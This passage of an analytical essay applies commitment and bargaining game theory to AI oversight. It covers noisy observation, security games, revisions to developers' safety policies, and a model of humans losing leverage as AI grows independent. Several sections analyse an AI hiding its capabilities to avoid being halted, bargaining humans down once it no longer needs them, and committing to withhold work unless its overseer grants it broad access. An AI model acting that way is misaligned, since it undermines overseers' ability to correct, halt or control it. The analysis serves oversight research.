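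Suppose the follower sees the wrong choice 1 per cent of the time. If it is certain that the leader will pick high output, it dismisses any sighting of low output as an error and always picks low output itself. The leader could then earn 6.40 by switching to low output. So unless someone randomises, the leader gets 3.20 in the only equilibrium, as if nobody had moved first. This is true for any error rate above zero.

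Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on ruling out randomisation. They found a mixed equilibrium in which play stays close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. In the example, with error rate $\varepsilon$, the leader picks high output with probability $1-\varepsilon$. When the follower sees low output, the observation is then equally likely to be correct or mistaken, so the follower is indifferent between high and low output. It chooses low output with probability $(1-4\varepsilon)/(2-4\varepsilon)$, which makes the leader indifferent too. The leader earns 4.78 at 1 per cent noise and 4.60 at 10 per cent.

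Huck and Müller tested the two predictions on students, with 20 leaders in each condition. At 1 per cent noise, 19 of the 20 leaders chose high output in the fifth and last round. At 10 per cent noise, the number who did so rose from 7 in the first round to 14 in the last. As the students gained experience, their play therefore moved towards van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium and away from Bagwell's.

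A similar problem arises when observing the leader's action has a cost. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, even a small cost makes equilibrium payoffs in many standard games the same as if the follower could not observe the action at all. A follower that is sure what it would see has no reason to pay to look, and if it doesn't look, the leader has no reason to stick to its choice. Commitment regains its value if followers make the kind of errors that the logit model describes, so a more precise follower may be harder to lead. An overseer can avoid the problem by putting its rule in something the AI system already reads, such as its instructions.

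### When the order of moves matters less

In some games, the leader can use the same strategy whether or not the follower can observe it. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues studied a defender who divides resources among targets and an attacker who picks one in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2011). They proved that the defender's best commitment is also a Nash strategy if any resource that can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. The reviewer in the earlier example, who split time 5/7 to 2/7 between two domains, should therefore keep that split even if the attacker can't observe it.

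The condition fails if a reviewer has to cover targets in fixed pairs, for example either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4.

| | Attacker's payoff, covered / uncovered | Defender's payoff, covered / uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 2 / 5 | 10 / 9 |
| Target 2 | 3 / 4 | −2 / −3 |
| Targets 3 and 4 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |

The defender wants the attacker to choose target 1. If the defender covers targets 1 and 2 half the time, the attacker gets 3.5 from either one, and the defender can expect 9.5. Any more coverage would make target 2 the better choice for the attacker. But if the attacker can't see the policy, the defender has no reason to cover targets 3 and 4, which nobody will attack, so it always covers targets 1 and 2. The attacker then chooses target 2, and the defender gets −2.

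In random ten-target games that did not meet the condition, the best commitment was still a Nash strategy in more than 94 per cent of cases. Exceptions were common when the attacker could hit two or three targets at once. A system that can run many copies of itself resembles an attacker that can hit several targets at once, so whether it can see the overseer's commitment may matter more as capability grows.

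These games also have a fixed number of inspectors and no cost per inspection. The uncommitted auditor described earlier tolerated some violations because each check had a cost. An overseer can therefore rely less on its own resolve if it pays reviewers in advance and gives them no other work.

### Why leaders go back on their word

Once the follower has acted, carrying out a threat may only cost the leader. Suppose a company announces that it will delay any model that fails an alignment test until it has fixed the model. A sound model is worth 10 to the company, a flawed one is worth 6, and a delay costs $D$. If staff believe the announcement, they work harder on safety, and 10 per cent of models fail instead of 50 per cent. The company then earns

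$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (10 - D) = 10 - 0.1D$$

on average. If staff expect it to release failing models anyway, it earns $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 6 = 8$. The commitment is worth making as long as $D$ is below 20.

But when a model fails, delaying it leaves the company with $10 - D$ and releasing it leaves 6, so keeping the promise is the worse choice once $D$ is above 4. When $D$ is between 4 and 20, the company gains from the commitment on average but would rather break it whenever a model fails. If more capable models earn more, delaying them costs more, so a promise that was easy to keep when the company made it can become hard to keep.

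Doubt about the leader's resolve weakens deterrence just as missed violations do. If an evaluator that exposes a violation imposes the penalty only with probability $h$, the deterrence condition for audits becomes

$$a\,d\,h \ge \frac{g}{g+L}.$$

With the earlier values of $g=1$, $L=4$ and a detection rate of 0.8, auditing a quarter of submissions is enough only if the penalty is certain. If developers expect the penalty to be imposed half the time, the evaluator has to audit half of all submissions. If they expect it to be imposed less than a quarter of the time, no audit rate is enough.

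### A promise dropped and a release delayed

Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 was partly meant to bind the company. Anthropic recalls, in its account of the February 2026 revision, hoping that the policy would make safeguards a requirement for training and releasing models, and that rivals would adopt similar rules. It reports some success on both counts. It built better filters against requests for help with biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within months.

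Anthropic nevertheless dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, mainly because of competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In the example above, this amounts to a very high $D$ that includes lost safety as well as lost revenue.

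Anthropic's other reasons concern whether it could keep the promise at all. The thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Stronger models became available before the lengthy laboratory trials ended. Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and some of the safeguards it might need were beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND describes its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

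Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. If it has clear evidence of a significant lead in highly capable models, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has the lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. A conditional promise like the second can encourage rivals to be careful, but only if they can show that they are. If every developer adopted it, each could end up waiting for evidence from the others. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether it is in either situation.

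The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. In their analysis for GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund point out that the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second allowed this whenever a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

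Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own policies. A pause would have been a credible signal of danger, but a report that admits high risk while justifying a release will attract less attention. They also describe critics who have less trust in Anthropic's new commitments because the company let people believe the old one was binding. On balance, they prefer an open change to a promise Anthropic would not have kept.

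Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who contrasted the new, more flexible approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase alludes to Odysseus, who has his crew tie him up because he knows he will later want to steer towards the Sirens, and a more flexible policy gives up that protection. Anthropic had issued three further versions of the policy by the end of May 2026, so anyone relying on it has to consider both the current commitments and how the next version might change them.

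OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, saying in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Holding back a model is better evidence of resolve than a written policy. But releasing a model that fell short might have hurt OpenAI more than waiting did, in which case it would have waited even without a commitment. A long delay while a competitor was ahead would be a stronger test.

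### How human leverage shrinks

An overseer's threats also depend on what it can still do to the other side. Mohseni models humans and AI as two parties bargaining over one unit of resources. With all the resources and human cooperation, the AI produces $\kappa$ of whatever it pursues. Without human labour and infrastructure, it produces only a fraction $\theta$ of that, so $\theta$ measures its independence. If bargaining fails, humans can also impose a cost on the AI equal to a fraction $\gamma$ of its full output. An AI that does not care about humans will agree to leave them a share $x$, large enough to keep their cooperation, only if

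$$x < (1-\theta) + \gamma.$$

The first term is what the AI gains from cooperating with humans, and the second is what it avoids losing in a conflict. Capability does not directly affect the first term, because raising $\kappa$ increases the AI's output by the same proportion with or without humans. But it does affect the second term. If humans can destroy or withhold at most a fixed amount $K$, then $\gamma = K/\kappa$, which shrinks as $\kappa$ rises.

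Suppose humans need 20 per cent of resources to be as well off as they were before AI, and can impose a loss of 3. The table shows the largest share the AI would agree to leave them.

| AI's full output $\kappa$ | Cost as a share of output | Limit if the AI is 90% independent | Limit if it is fully independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| 10 | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| 15 | 20% | 30% | 20% |
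| 30 | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 100 | 3% | 13% | 3% |

Humans can no longer secure their 20 per cent share once output reaches 15 if the AI is fully independent, or 30 if it still depends on them for a tenth of its output. At an output of 100, they would need the ability to impose a loss of more than 20 on an independent AI to secure that share.

These are upper limits, and an AI with more bargaining power will leave humans less. Bargaining guarantees humans only what they would have if negotiations failed, which may be less than they had before AI. If a breakdown would halve their welfare, they could end up with little more than half, even if the AI depends on them completely.

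People also have leverage only if the AI can't replace them. Mohseni proves that if several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would without a deal. A small group that controls all the chips could do well for much longer than everyone else.

If humans have no leverage left, they are better off than before AI only if the AI gives enough weight to their welfare. Let $\alpha$ be that weight, with the rest going to the AI's own goal. In the example, if the AI is fully independent and humans can't impose any cost, $\alpha$ has to be at least 0.76 at an output of 10 and 0.97 at an output of 100. The exact numbers depend on the units we use for the two payoffs. Mohseni assumes that the AI grows more independent, as mentioned earlier, and that the costs humans can impose fail to keep up with its output.

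### Halting now or bargaining later

Humans may foresee this loss of leverage and prevent it. In Mohseni's two-period version, humans and AI reach an agreement in the first period. Humans can then halt the transition to more capable, independent AI and keep their current payoffs, or let it continue and bargain with the AI again once it is stronger.

Suppose humans now get 70 and the AI gets 30. Continuing would raise the total to 1,000, but the AI would then be strong enough to leave humans with only 50. Humans therefore halt, and both sides lose the chance of something better. If the AI could bind itself to leaving humans 100, they would let it continue and it would get 900. If it can't bind itself, humans can't rely on its promise, because it will prefer to leave them only 50 once it is strong enough. Mohseni proves that if the AI can commit in the first period to a later share, humans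 halt only when no later division would be better for both sides than halting.

A commitment device is therefore useful to the AI as well as to humans. Mohseni argues for building one early because the two sides can bargain over its terms. If the two sides in the example bargained now and split the gain of 900 equally, humans would get 520. If they waited until after the transition, the same device would guarantee humans only the 50 that the AI was going to leave them anyway. The device also has to bind an AI that may later be able to outthink whoever enforces it, and bargaining early does not solve that problem.

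Enough alignment can replace the device, but a moderate amount can make matters worse. In one of Mohseni's examples, humans halt unnecessarily in most second-period situations when the AI has no concern for them, and in even more when it has some. A moderately aligned AI gives humans a better deal in the first period, which leaves them with more to lose by continuing. Unnecessary halting disappears only when alignment is close to perfect.

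Halting is a more credible threat than many because humans do it when it is already their best choice. But the model treats humans as one party. Anthropic argues against pausing alone because a single developer can give up its position without stopping the transition. Humans also have to know how capable the AI is, and a system that expects them to halt it has a reason to hide its capabilities.

### Objections to the bargaining model

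One objection is that an AI's goals may be satiable, so that beyond some point it gains little from extra resources. Matthew Barnett argues that such an AI would have little reason to harm humans, who are cheap to satisfy. Mohseni agrees if humans care only about what they consume. But they may also want to keep the ability to correct the AI. If they give this ability a weight of $c$ and would use it with probability $\rho$, an AI with a satisfied goal and nearly all the bargaining power will accept correction only if

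$$\alpha \ge \frac{\rho}{\rho + c}.$$

With $c = 0.5$, the AI needs an $\alpha$ of at least 0.17 to accept oversight if humans would correct it 10 per cent of the time, and at least 0.64 if they would correct it 90 per cent of the time. The AI therefore has to care more about humans to accept more effective oversight. This requirement does not rise with capability, so satiable goals remove the need for near-perfect alignment.

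Economic growth might also help, because a richer world could keep humans comfortable with a tiny share of its resources. Mohseni replies that an indifferent AI has no reason to keep humans, however few resources they use, if it doesn't need them and they can't threaten it. The argument from growth is stronger if humans can still impose some loss on the AI. If technology cuts the share they need from 20 to 2 per cent while the AI's output rises tenfold, the threat of a fixed loss protects them as well as it did before. But people will always need some land, food and energy, so this share can't fall forever.

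An independent AI with open-ended goals could leave humans worse off without attacking them, because it would compete with them for land and energy. Mohseni accepts that humans would keep what they had before AI if the AI left them alone.

Institutions could also protect humans. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, so that repeated trade benefits both sides. Mohseni objects that trade restrains an AI only while trading is worth more to it than breaking the rules, and that the value of trade to the AI falls to zero as it stops needing humans. After that, a law binds the AI only if an enforcer is strong enough to impose it. If the enforcer is another AI, human protection depends on how much that AI cares about humans, and if the enforcer is a constraint inside the system, it is a form of alignment. This argument is a good reply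 to the view that existing law will be enough, but it doesn't rule out laws that keep AI dependent on humans for longer.

### When the AI system can commit better

A capable system might also take the lead. Suppose an overseer chooses how much access to give a system, which then either works or withholds its work. The overseer's payoff comes first:

| | Work | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow access** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
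| **Broad access** | 2, 3 | −1, 0 |

If the overseer commits first, it grants narrow access. The system works, because it gets 1 instead of 0, and the overseer gets 3. If the system can instead commit first to working only with broad access, the overseer must choose between 2 and 0, so it grants broad access and the system gets 3. This threat is credible only if the system cannot reconsider, because under narrow access it would get 1 by working and 0 by refusing.

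Readable code can make such a threat believable. In Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 work on program equilibrium, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. This can make cooperation stable even in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where each side would otherwise gain by betraying the other. For example, a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself gives the other player a reason to submit the same program. But a readable program can also contain a threat. An overseer that runs a copy of a system with frozen weights may find that the system really does withhold its work when given narrow access, and the overseer's best response is then to give in.

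The overseer can retrain or replace the system, an option that players in these games usually lack. If doing so restores the original outcome but lowers the overseer's payoff by $k$, the overseer gets $3 - k$, which is better than giving in as long as $k$ is below 1. The system can therefore lead only if $k$ is at least 1. Heavy reliance on one system raises $k$, much as a side in Mohseni's model grows stronger when the other depends on it.

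The overseer could also bind itself to narrow access before it examines the system. This works if the system learns of the commitment and can still adapt. If both have already bound themselves, the overseer grants narrow access, the system withholds its work, and both get 0.

Human overseers are at a disadvantage in such a contest. Anyone with a copy of an AI system can test how it responds, but nobody can test a company's board this way to see whether it will keep a policy when a competitor pulls ahead. A capable system would have to judge from the company's record, and the better it predicts people, the less an overseer can gain from bluffing. Technical controls can make the overseer's commitment easier to check. For example, if broad access requires approval from an outside body, the company can't grant it alone, even if it wants to.
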